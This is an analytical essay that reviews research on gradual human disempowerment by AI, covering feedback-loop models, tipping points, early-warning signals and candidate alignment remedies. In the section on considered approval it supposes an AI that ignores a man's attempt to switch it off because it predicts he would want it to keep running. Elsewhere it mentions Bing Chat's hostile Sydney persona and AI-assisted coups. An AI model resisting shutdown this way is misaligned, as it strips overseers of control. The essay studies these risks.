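The skills loop can start before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them study languages and firms train fewer translators. The resulting shortage gives customers another reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can make a forecast come true even if the forecast overestimated AI. A balancing loop can counter this. If AI translation disappoints, the remaining translators can charge more, and their high fees attract students again. Whether that happens in time depends on how long training takes and how fast AI improves meanwhile.

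In the redistribution loop, if AI takes over most paid work, a government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People then depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the state takes over the labour market's role of providing income and gains economic leverage over its citizens. They see the same danger in other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and giving voters more direct power leaves the state more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

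Oil states lend some support to the worry that governments neglect people they don't need. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since many live on state payments and politicians still compete for their votes. But their governments depend on taxes from younger workers, who expect pensions of their own, so the comparison is of limited use for a country where hardly anyone works.

The culture loop has the weakest evidence. Experiments have found that a conversation with AI can move political opinions slightly, but nobody has shown that such shifts last for years or lead people to give AI more power. The best-documented reinforcing loop in AI culture is a smaller one that has already occurred. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text became training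 data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behave like Sydney. AI companies also noticed the persona and now usually modify their products to keep it from emerging, which acts as a balancing loop.

### How the strength of the links decides the outcome

A small model shows why it isn't enough to know that a loop exists. Let x be the share of human influence lost in the economy and y the share lost in the state, so that 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. They change as follows:

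x' = s + ay − rx

y' = bx − qy

Here x' and y' are the changes in x and y per year. Automation reduces people's influence in the economy at rate s. Losses of influence in the state cause losses in the economy with strength a, for example when a government stops protecting workers. Losses in the economy cause losses in the state with strength b. The economy repairs its losses at rate r, perhaps through new jobs and unions, and the state repairs its losses at rate q, through elections and courts.

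An extra loss of 1 in the economy eventually adds b/q to the loss in the state, and each unit of loss in the state adds a/r to the loss in the economy. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original loss by ab/(rq). The losses settle if ab is less than rq, because each round is then smaller than the last, and keep growing if ab is greater.

Take a = b = 0.3 and s = 0.1. The table compares strong and weak repair, starting from no losses.

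| | r = q = 0.5 | r = q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each round compared with the one before | 36% | 144% |
| Economic influence lost after 2 years | 13% | 17% |
| Economic influence lost after 10 years | 28% | 74% |
| Final loss in the economy | 31% | Total, after about 13 years |

With strong repair, the loss settles at about 0.31, compared with 0.2 if the two systems were not coupled. The coupling therefore increases the loss by about half but doesn't cause a catastrophe. With weak repair, the same coupling produces runaway loss. After two years, the societies with strong and weak repair would still look much alike, and nobody could confidently tell them apart using indicators as noisy as the existing ones.

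Whether loss becomes runaway does not depend on s, the push from automation. If automation went half as fast in the society with weak repair, total loss would come after about 21 years instead of 13. To prevent it, people would have to use the extra time to weaken a link or strengthen repair. Cutting either link completely would make runaway loss impossible, however strong the other was. Ecologists have found something similar in more elaborate models. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), one system's collapse may not be enough to start a cascade if its coupling to the others is weak.

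The model is only illustrative. Nobody knows the values of a, b, r and q, and it may not make sense to reduce influence to one number per system. The model also assumes that repair starts immediately, whereas real governments wait for statistics, elections and legislation. If the economy's repair, at a rate of 0.5, responded to the level of losses more than about three years earlier, it would overshoot and cause growing swings, even with no coupling to the state. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) includes a scenario in which stabilising feedback is weak and late, and the system accelerates into instability. That scenario also strengthens the destabilising links, so it doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

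### Tipping points and reversibility

In the first model, repair keeps working at the same rate however much influence people have lost. This is probably too optimistic, because people repair losses by using the influence they have left. A second model allows for this:

x' = p − x(1 − x)

Here p is a constant pressure that takes influence away, and x(1 − x) is the correction. The correction can be read as people's reason to resist, which grows with their losses (x), multiplied by the influence they have left to resist with (1 − x). It is weak when people have lost very little or nearly all of their influence, and strongest when they have lost half.

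When the pressure p is 0.16, losses settle at 0.2. If a shock pushed them up to 0.7, they would fall back to 0.2 by themselves. Above 0.8, the correction is weaker than the pressure, so losses keep growing. The correction never exceeds 0.25, so if p is above 0.25, losses grow until they are total.

A tipping point is a level beyond which a change continues even after its cause is removed. Suppose a surge of automation raises the pressure p from 0.16 to 0.3 and then ends. If the surge lasts eight years, losses reach 76% and then fall back to 20%. If it lasts nine years, losses reach 92% and keep growing, even though p is back at 0.16, a level society used to withstand. Reversing the losses would then require lowering p below about 0.07, less than half its level before the surge.

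If p fell to zero, any loss except a total one would eventually reverse. In this model, losses become irreversible mainly because the people who want to reduce the pressure have too little influence left to do so. Like the first model, this one is an illustration, and there is no evidence that human influence has a tipping point at 0.8 or anywhere else.

Research on resilience offers some reason to think that gradual losses could become hard to reverse. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience in a model* (2026) describes how growing inequality and changing social norms can gradually reduce a society's ability to absorb shocks, until a smaller shock is enough to push it into a state that is hard or impossible to leave. But slow build-up doesn't always end this way. Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American shares lost almost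 $1 trillion in value after years of growth in automated trading, but rebounded within half an hour.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to locate a tipping point. It models how human capability and delegation to AI affect each other. In the model, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves, and learn faster if they already know something. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate, and they delegate more when AI is better than they are or when others are delegating. Capability is scored from 0 to 1 for both people and AI. In simulations, human capability stays above 0.8 as long as AI capability is below 0.8, but drops to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.9. The steepest fall comes when AI capability is about 0.85.

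Park and colleagues took the rates of forgetting from studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS. They acknowledge that this evidence supports the rates but not the threshold, which follows from the form of the equations. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, so a smooth curve with no tipping point would have fitted just as well. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but accept that this fit can't show that the technology caused the decline.

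In Park and colleagues' benchmark comparison, AI reached 0.86 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 with GPT-4o in May 2024. If the threshold is real and benchmark scores are a fair guide, a broad collapse of skills should already be under way in the occupations that use AI most. Researchers can check whether it is, though Park and colleagues warn that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in practice.

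They also claim, less convincingly, that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, because people with almost no skill learn almost nothing. But every child starts with no algebra, and most learn some within a few years if somebody can teach them. The supply of teachers, textbooks and apprenticeships could take a very long time to rebuild. Park and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they vary the capacity to relearn, and recommend protecting training programmes and documentation. Losses of skill are probably reversible while enough experts remain to train others, but much less so afterwards.

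### Competition, culture or neglect

Many writers treat competition as the main driver. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate their operations to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually the companies supply each other and have no commercial reason to look after people. MacInnes and co-authors apply the same logic to states, arguing that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If they are right, the best remedy is an agreement that stops rivals from undercutting each other.

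Douglas replies that society already contains many patterns that seek influence and can do so without a competitor. A world government that regulated competition would still have officials who build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes.

Of the four loops, such a government would probably weaken the one between profits and policy a great deal, since firms would have less to gain from automating before their rivals. The skills loop would weaken less, because students would still avoid long training for work they expect AI to do. Redistribution would still leave people dependent on the state, and with a single world government they couldn't move to a better one. People would also keep talking to AI companions because they enjoy it. Competition therefore seems to explain much of the speed of disempowerment, but ending competition wouldn't completely solve the problem. It may also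 explain less of that speed than the theory suggests, given how much freedom the employers in the MIT interviews had.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that the spiral begins in culture. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but culture forms the values they use to judge such things. If AI gradually changes those values, people may experience the result as a change in what they want and see nothing to resist. Sahoo describes AI taking over three cultural roles: producing works, selecting what people see, and talking through people's beliefs with them. AI strengthens the effect because it generates and tests ideas faster than societies can learn to handle them, its training data favour dominant groups, and its output becomes training data for later models.

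The paper's point about values is serious because a change in values would weaken the correction in all the other loops. If people came to believe that AI should make political decisions, they wouldn't use their votes to prevent it. But the paper offers little new data, and its evidence that the process has started is a general claim about how social media algorithms have affected politics. The claim that cultural loss conceals itself also calls for caution, since it could explain away any lack of evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what people value now and later asking both the same people and new generations. This would show a change in values even if nobody felt it as a loss, though researchers would still have to work out how much of it AI had caused.

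Sahoo argues that institutions' neglect of slow problems could also disempower people. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems choose information that holds people's attention, so vivid crises crowd out gradual ones. Agencies move money and staff from prevention to emergencies, and specialists in long-term risks leave. With less expertise, officials rely more on AI, which continues to follow values that people have since revised. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity to govern falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards.

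These figures are worth very little as forecasts. In Sahoo's equation, each year's capacity is the previous year's capacity minus a loss from delegation (8% if officials delegate everything) and a further 9% if the capacity goes unused. No term lets capacity grow. As long as officials keep delegating, capacity will eventually fall below any threshold, which is why it does so under every set of parameters Sahoo tries, after 8 to 50 years. Without a growth term, the equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for a full redesign of institutions.

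The historical test is also unconvincing. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But if $150 billion were 86% of federal spending, the total would have been about $174 billion, and the federal government spends trillions. The mechanism remains plausible, since most people have seen an urgent task displace an important one. It can also work in the other direction, because a vivid AI scandal could bring a neglected problem to the top of the agenda.

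In a closed loop, where disempowerment starts matters less than this debate suggests. In the first model, a disturbance that began in the state would keep growing under exactly the same condition as one that began in the economy. For research, it matters more which links are strong and which are easiest to weaken. Culture would be the critical system if it had especially strong effects on the other two, even if people first lost influence at work.

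### Protest, conflict and self-correction

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They portray people as onlookers while society moves towards catastrophe, although technological upheavals have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have struck for rules on AI, activists have gone on hunger strike against frontier AI development, and others have tried to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data.

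Jedlička also thinks that people respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does. If workers blame AI for layoffs, they may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. People who feel that AI is restricting their freedom may resist to restore it, an effect psychologists call reactance. Expectations of advanced AI could therefore change politics enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. People alarmed by a prediction of disempowerment might even prevent it from coming true.

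Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, votes, protests and revolution, but argue that AI will weaken all of them, so the charge that gradual scenarios leave out balancing loops is too strong. In terms of the second model, Jedlička writes mainly about grievance, which strengthens correction at first, while Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about leverage, and losing leverage weakens correction later. Both can be right. The open question is how much influence people will already have lost when grievance becomes strong enough to matter, which neither side estimates.

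Protest and other conflict could increase disempowerment as well as reduce it. Jedlička expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a bloc that defends the AI order against its opponents. A government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the status quo for decades. Fear of unrest could also lead a government to automate its police sooner. Conflict also makes the future harder to predict.

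The broader objection is that society will correct itself because everyone has an incentive to avoid disaster. History gives this some support, since Jedlička notes that societies have often escaped technological traps. But heidentifies a survivorship bias, because only societies that survived can look back on their escapes. The outcomes of past protests are also weak evidence about a society that needs few workers or soldiers, because earlier protesters faced employers and governments that needed both.

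Timing is another difficulty. In a simplified economic scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers would have the least to complain about when their leverage was greatest. The second model has a similar problem. During the surge in pressure, losses grow most slowly when people have lost half their influence, because correction peaks at that point. Observers might reasonably conclude that society was bringing the problem under control just before losses sped up again.

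Self-correction may still work. Unrest often surprises even the people who take part in it, so a quiet period is poor evidence that people have become passive. Countries will also respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections and welfare states may absorb the shock better than American institutions. That would give other countries an example to follow, unless the countries that protect people fall behind economically. Kulveit and colleagues fear that they could, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries whose people have lost the most influence.

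A more specific hope, which Douglas lists among the common counterarguments, is that AI will help citizens coordinate more than it helps governments control them. AI could summarise a proposed law for millions of people, find those with a common interest and negotiate an agreement among them. In the first model this would raise r and q. But firms could use AI to lobby, and governments could use it to predict and prevent protests, which would raise a and b. If AI doubled all four numbers, the losses would settle or run away just as before. The counterargument therefore holds only if AI helps citizens more than the organisations they are trying to influence. There is no obvious reason to expect this by default, since those organisations can usually afford more computing power.

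Douglas thinks that near-perfect bargaining by AI delegates faithful to their owners would greatly reduce many, but not all, of these dangers. But people need something to bargain with, such as votes, property or scarce skills. Jedlička observes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. So it is reasonable to hope that bargaining will help in the early stages, when people could use it to secure lasting protections.

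### Estimating the strength of a loop

Researchers can't tell how strongly the economy and the state affect each other from data on how they change together, because a new generation of AI could reduce human influence in both at once without either loss causing the other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that similar incentives push each system towards misalignment independently. If they are right, losses will rise together even where the systems have little effect on each other, and researchers who rely on a simple correlation will overestimate the danger of runaway loss.

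Measuring losses at a single moment can also fail to show how fragile a society is. Suppose two societies both have a = 0.3, r = 0.5 and s = 0.1. In one, the economy strongly affects the state, and the state repairs itself quickly (b = 0.6, q = 1). In the other, the effect is much weaker and the repair much slower (b = 0.15, q = 0.25). Losses settle at the same levels in both societies, 31% in the economy and 19% in the state. But if something reduces q by 0.2 in both, losses settle again in the first society and keep growing in the second. Researchers would have to watch how each society recovers from a disturbance to distinguish them beforehand.

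Natural experiments could help researchers study single links. In these, an event affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so the unaffected people serve as a control group. For the skills loop, researchers could look at a sudden advance that made one occupation seem likely to disappear but left a similar one alone. Comparing enrolment and apprenticeships in the two before AI had replaced anyone would isolate the effect of expecting job losses. A long outage or a national ban on an AI service could show whether people regain skills once they have to work without it. Randomised trials that vary access to AI and follow people's skills over time, as Park and colleagues propose, would be better than natural experiments.

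If some states tightened their lobbying rules while AI profits rose everywhere, researchers could study the link between money and policy by comparing what each legislature did next. If a government introduced a basic income in some towns before others, they could check whether recipients voted less or complained less about public services, and whether politicians gave them less attention. They could make a similar comparison for culture if a social media company changed its algorithm in a few countries first.

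These studies would measure the links only on a small scale. A town on a basic income still belongs to a country that needs taxpayers, so it can't show what happens when the whole state stops needing them. The links may also change as AI improves. Knowing that a link is weak today would still be useful, and researchers could repeat the measurements every few years to see whether it was getting stronger.

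### How reliable are early-warning signals?

If human influence has a tipping point, the most useful evidence would be a signal that it is near. Ecologists and climate scientists often look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. In the second model, society recovers from half of a small disturbance in about 14 months at p = 0.16, and in about three and a half years at p = 0.24, just below the limit of 0.25. Fluctuations therefore last longer and grow larger near the limit, and researchers can look for this pattern without knowing what causes it.

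With yearly figures, researchers would need roughly a century of observations at each level of pressure to tell those two recovery rates apart with confidence. Monthly figures would help less than one might think, because a slow recovery takes years no matter how often it is measured.

A test on honeybees shows how the method can fall short even under better conditions. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined whether frequent temperature readings could reveal which colonies were about to collapse. The researchers asked separately whether the system can have the right kind of transition, whether the available data can reveal the signal, and whether the signal predicts the outcome.

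Bee colonies passed the first test in mathematical models, where a colony shrinks as more foragers die, recovers more slowly from disturbances, and collapses when the death rate passes a critical value. The second test was harder to pass because, although the signals were clear in simulations with 10,000 days (over 27 years) of data, detecting them took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. Results on the third test were poor. Real hives that collapsed showed the expected trends, but so did many that survived, and the trends barely separated the two groups. A simple fall in average temperature worked slightly better, but still not well.

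Nobody has yet shown that human influence has a tipping point of the right kind, so even the first of these tests remains unmet. Critical slowing down appears when conditions change gradually, but sudden shocks and rapid changes can push a system past a tipping point without warning. AI may well develop too fast for the method to work.

Research on other complex systems raises further problems for early warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the fast parts of a system can dominate the data and hide a weakness in the slow parts until just before the tipping point. For example, opinion polls and share prices might recover quickly from every shock while expertise and civic organisations decayed. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases in which scientists could get a warning for the first system in a chain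 but not for the one it affects. There might therefore be timely signs of trouble in the economy but none before the state reached its own tipping point. The same paper cautions that researchers who choose their data and thresholds afterwards can find an accurate signal for almost any past collapse.

An unreliable warning signal can still be worth using. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, recommend weighing the consequences of false alarms and missed warnings, and making predictions for a fixed period so that others can check them. Suppose 10 of 100 professions are close to an irreversible loss of skill, and a signal flags 7 of those 10 but also 36 of the other 90. More than four fifths of the alarms are false. The signal would be far too unreliable to justify banning AI in a profession, but it could reasonably justify requiring the profession's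 members to work without AI one day a week. In Park and colleagues' simulations, doing a fifth of tasks without AI nearly doubled the capability that people kept, from 0.16 to 0.31.

Such practice days would also produce better data than waiting for random fluctuations to reveal how resilient a hospital or a ministry is. Once a year, managers could switch off the institution's AI for a day and record how much of its work people can still do. If staff took longer each time to return to normal performance, managers would have measured slowing recovery directly, while the institution still had people who remembered how to do the work.

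## Which alignment research would help

Most alignment research aims at intent alignment, in which an AI system tries to do what its user or operator wants. People who worry about gradual disempowerment think intent alignment isn't enough to prevent it, because an AI system can faithfully serve a company that no longer needs workers or a government that no longer needs taxpayers. Critics think intent alignment would solve most of the problem, because people with capable, honest AI could ask it where society was heading and how to keep their place in it. If the critics are right, preventing gradual disempowerment would take little alignment research beyond intent alignment.

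### Would aligned AI be enough?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued the optimistic case in most detail. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he claims that the problem would mostly disappear if everyone had an aligned AI representative that helped them use the power they have now. This representative would notice, for example, if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were about to lose control of a democracy. Greenblatt thinks a small group could well end up with most of the power, and that misaligned AI could disempower everybody, but he doubts that gradual disempowerment would do so by itself. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them respond.

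This argument has five premises:

1. Capable AI would foresee the loss of influence and warn people, even if the warning harmed whoever runs the AI.
2. People would ask for such advice and believe it.
3. The people who heard the warning would still have the power to act on it, and would want to.
4. They could act without falling too far behind rivals who ignored the warning.
5. If the remedy required many people to act together, they would manage it.

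Researchers can already test the first two premises by checking how candidly models warn people and how people respond. The premise that models will be candid is the more doubtful of the two, because a government that supervises its citizens' AI could let the AI diagnose the country's problems but forbid it to help anyone organise for reform.

On the third premise, optimists point out that directors, shareholders and politicians want to keep their power, so no one needs to be altruistic. Sceptics reply that leaders already serve their institutions as much as they direct them. A chief executive whose company grows quickly under AI management, for example, may feel more powerful. Even if the optimists are right about leaders, self-interest would only ensure that somebody keeps power, which doesn't protect people who have little to begin with.

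The fourth premise is closely related to the assumption in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Christiano's version is that people with aligned AI could use a similar strategy to any that an unaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain long-term influence. They would gain about as much influence, and could decide later what to do with it. If such people started with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

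Christiano lists many exceptions. Aligning AI may be too hard, and values may drift from one generation to the next. People are fragile, so an opponent that doesn't need food or clean air can threaten their supply of both. People are also open to persuasion, and an AI with fixed goals may not be. An opponent that cares less about survival can take more reckless risks or drive a harder bargain, and AI systems may coordinate better than people do. Many people also care about things other than long-term influence and will spend resources that an AI would invest.

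Even without these exceptions, strategy-stealing would preserve only the share of resources people hold when it begins. Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year in wages and has $20,000 in savings. If AI makes its labour worthless, the household loses most of its wealth, which was its ability to work. Even if it invests its savings as well as anyone else, at a 10% return, its income falls to $2,000 a year.

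The premise also depends on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI run everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other keeps people in charge. If the second grows by 19% a year, it will still make up about 40% of their combined size after 50 years. If it grows by 10%, it will make up about 1%. Optimists expect the slowdown to be small, since owners could let AI make the decisions while keeping the profits and the right to dismiss it. Researchers could estimate the slowdown in individual industries, though it may change as AI improves.

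The fifth premise is the weakest, since people often fail to coordinate even when they all see a disaster coming. Experiments could show whether AI helps groups of strangers cooperate, but probably not whether it would help nations cooperate.

### AI delegates

An AI delegate bargains, argues or votes for a person. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of buying a house, where AI could provide cheap negotiating expertise. It also suggests that AI could represent people in lawmaking that affects them when they lack the capacity to take part themselves. This would preserve ordinary people's influence by giving them some of the help that large organisations get from lawyers and lobbyists.

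Greenblatt ranks delegates second among his preferred interventions. His first choice is mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to give outsiders the technical access they need to retrain models. Outside firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user, without AI companies having to publish their models for anyone to copy. Further safeguards would have to prevent misuse, such as designing bioweapons. His third choice is greater public awareness, partly so that people negotiate while they still have power. He describes the list as quick guesses that took him about an hour and a half. One commenter objected that the right to retrain models wouldn't give the public the most advanced ones or take away the AI companies' profits. Greenblatt would address the first problem by pressing companies to release models more often.

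In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) replies that companies and states will have delegates too, and probably stronger ones. He imagines that individuals now have 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states have 20% each. If delegates made individuals twice as effective but made companies and states five times as effective, individuals' share would fall to 37.5%, even though each person could do more than before.

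A person who sues a large company today has some chance of outsmarting it, because the company also has to rely on human brains. Companies lose information as it passes between employees, and Kulveit expects AI to remove much of this disadvantage. A company's AI systems can share information and pursue one strategy, while AI delegates representing millions of individuals have to reconcile millions of different goals. He still thinks delegates would help, but he thinks people also need something like a state that is aligned with empowering its citizens.

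A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that while AI is still limited, skilled and wealthy users will get more out of it than everyone else. By the time AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, the commenter says, most people may already have lost their bargaining power. Another commenter replies that the powerful aren't a single group, and that some of them would have reasons to defend a system of delegates against the others.

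There is little evidence on how much a stronger delegate would gain at a weaker one's expense, though the arguments on both sides of the debate depend on the answer. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems bargained with each other, but had to cut them back to almost nothing for lack of funding. Such experiments take a lot of engineering and computing power.

### Training on considered approval

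Companies train models partly on whether people approve of an answer when they first see it, which is a poor guide to whether the answer disempowered them. An alternative is to train on whether people approve after they have checked the facts, thought it over and lived with the result. This would reward an assistant less for flattering users or making decisions they would later wish they had made themselves.

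*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the choice to an old one in politics, between representatives who do what voters tell them and those who do what they judge best for voters. The first kind of AI is trained to imitate people's past choices. The second is trained to maximise a reward that stands for people's true welfare, even when this conflicts with what they want in the short term. The paper traces a more ambitious version to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of extrapolated volition, the values we would have if we were better informed, more rational and had more time to deliberate.

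The main objection to an AI that does what somebody would want on reflection is that it has to predict what that is, and may put its prediction ahead of what they say. If it concludes that a man would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it could ignore his attempt to switch it off. But an AI that only follows his present wishes will repeat his mistakes, and he may lose out to rivals whose AI doesn't.

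A more modest approach is to collect people's considered opinions instead of predicting them. Developers could ask users to rate the same advice again two weeks later, or pay a smaller group to research a question before judging the answers. In Greenblatt's version, an adviser would point out where a person might change their mind on reflection, unless the person asked it not to. These methods leave people in control but cost more than instant ratings. They also can't detect influence that people have come to endorse.

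### Refusing to help concentrate power

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some refuse. As AI replaces soldiers and officials, this check on power will weaken unless AI systems refuse as well. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to serve as this check by refusing to help people concentrate power illegitimately.

AI would have to refuse to help with a plot much more reliably than people do. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model replace them and all react the same way, with a 1% chance of refusing, the plotters have a 99% chance of success. Even if a model refuses 99.9% of the time, plotters who can make 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting its help at least once. They could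 also divide the plot into tasks that look harmless, or train a model that doesn't refuse.

Refusal by AI systems offers little protection against purely gradual disempowerment, because there is no plot for them to refuse to join. A firm that replaces a clerk or a ministry that automates an office may be acting legally and even sensibly. Refusal is more useful against the coup that Duvenaud thinks could follow once much of the military is automated.

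Teaching AI to obey the law could also backfire if people lose control of the law. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal imagines a government that reasonably requires everyone's AI to put the law above its other loyalties, then rewrites the law to give itself complete control. Models that refuse to help destabilise a government might also refuse to help protesters and reformers. A better rule might be to refuse help with changes that the people affected could neither challenge nor reverse, though this would be much harder for a model to judge than legality.

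### Benchmarks for teams of people and AI

AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI system working alone does better than people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that this standard steers developers towards AI that replaces people. They want benchmarks to measure how much better people do with AI than without it. If developers competed on these benchmarks, they would have more reason to build AI that asks questions, admits uncertainty and helps its users learn.

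Kulveit and colleagues propose scoring the quality of the human-AI team's work, how well the person and the AI communicate, and effects on the person, such as whether they learn and whether they rely on the AI appropriately. To keep costs down, developers would start with cheap tests of the AI alone, then use simulated users, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias.

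Existing results are mixed. The paper cites an experiment in which feedback from a language model brought non-experts' writing closer to expert quality, but having the model write the draft made experts' work worse. It also cites research in which adding an AI teammate often reduced communication and trust.

*CentaurEval* (2025) is a coding benchmark made up of tasks chosen because AI could hardly ever solve them alone. AI working alone solved at most 1.3% of the tasks, people working alone 17% to 20%, and the best human-AI teams 30% to 33%. Teams were only slightly faster than people working alone. These results show that people and AI can do more together than either can alone, but not how common such tasks are outside the benchmark. AI has become much better at coding since 2025, so the same tasks may no longer need a person.

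Douglas's list of projects includes benchmarks of this kind and better interfaces for working with AI. Greenblatt questioned the whole approach in the replies. He expects full automation soon anyway, so he thought these tools would at best delay it slightly or make people more productive in the meantime, and he couldn't see why either would help much. Douglas answered that the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is a crucial time to get useful things done, so it is worth extending. He also thought many developers pursue fully general agents because they are an easy target, and that better ideas for other products would draw some investment away from them.

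Greenblatt replied that the best way to make AI more useful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings replacement closer. He added that useful products would attract more investment in AI, and that any delay in replacement would be very small. Douglas suspected that their deeper disagreement was about how easily people can still influence what kind of advanced AI gets built. Greenblatt ranks anything that generally makes people with AI more competitive as a low priority, because companies already have huge incentives to work on it.

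Suppose teams in some profession score 120 points and AI alone scores 100, gaining 10 points a year. If the teams don't improve, AI alone would catch up in two years. A tool that raises the teams' score to 130 would delay this to three years. But if the tool also attracts enough investment for AI to gain 15 points a year, AI alone would still catch up in two.

Greenblatt is probably right about most commercial tools, because a company that can sell both assistance and replacement has little reason to keep them apart. Douglas's argument is stronger for features that only help when a person is present, such as asking good questions and explaining things clearly. Team benchmarks could help settle the matter if they also measured how well AI does alone. If work to raise the team score raised AI's solo score just as much, that work would not be prolonging the need for people.

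### Understandable outputs

People can challenge a decision only if they understand it well enough to see what is wrong with it. AI that makes its reasons, uncertainty and likely mistakes clear could therefore preserve people's influence even where it does most of the work.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and co-authors in which the most accurate AI didn't always make the best partner, because people struggled to predict when a complex model would fail. Suppose one AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and all its mistakes are among 20 cases of a type its user can recognise. If she handles those 20 herself and gets 16 right, the team scores 96. Another AI gets 93 right, but its mistakes follow no pattern she can see, so she can't tell which answers to reject and the team scores 93.

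Researchers have also built tools for examining what AI agents have done. Docent, for example, helps people search an agent's long logs, find odd behaviour and intervene.

A clear explanation can still be false, and people may trust an AI more just because it gives one. An AI that only does what its user can follow also puts her at a disadvantage against rivals whose AIs can use strategies too complicated to explain. The user could instead check a plan with the help of other AI systems, without fully understanding it herself. That would keep her competitive, but her influence would then depend on whether those systems were honest.

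### Human power as a training objective

Researchers have also begun to train AI to increase people's power directly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) does this for a coding assistant. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair it because the assistant misjudged what they wanted. The new assistant writes the obvious parts and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make.

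Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant on human-written programs, using a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 30% and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 20%. The overall probability falls from 90% to 81%, 41% and then 8%, so the assistant should stop after the third piece. The training needs only existing text, so nobody has to rate the suggestions.

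In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. It also nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate compared with an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. The results are promising for programmers' control over a piece of software, but they don't show that programmers keep any leverage over their employers. If language models get better at predicting what programmers will write, the same threshold will leave programmers with fewer decisions.

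Helping one person can also harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, leaving her colleagues unable to organise their own work. They simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. Depending on the conditions, helping the user reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, compared with a baseline such as an assistant that acts at random. If everyone had such an assistant, each could help its own user while harming other people.

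Yang and colleagues found that the rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective, even in the same worlds, and that more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. A better objective might therefore avoid much of the problem. However, unlike real colleagues, the simulated bystanders couldn't adapt or retaliate.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power covers everyone the AI affects and gives most weight to those with the least power. So far they have mainly worked out how an AI with this objective would behave in toy models. For example, if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once. By their formula, this raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%, after a small discount for delay. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the person might make a mistake while confirming.

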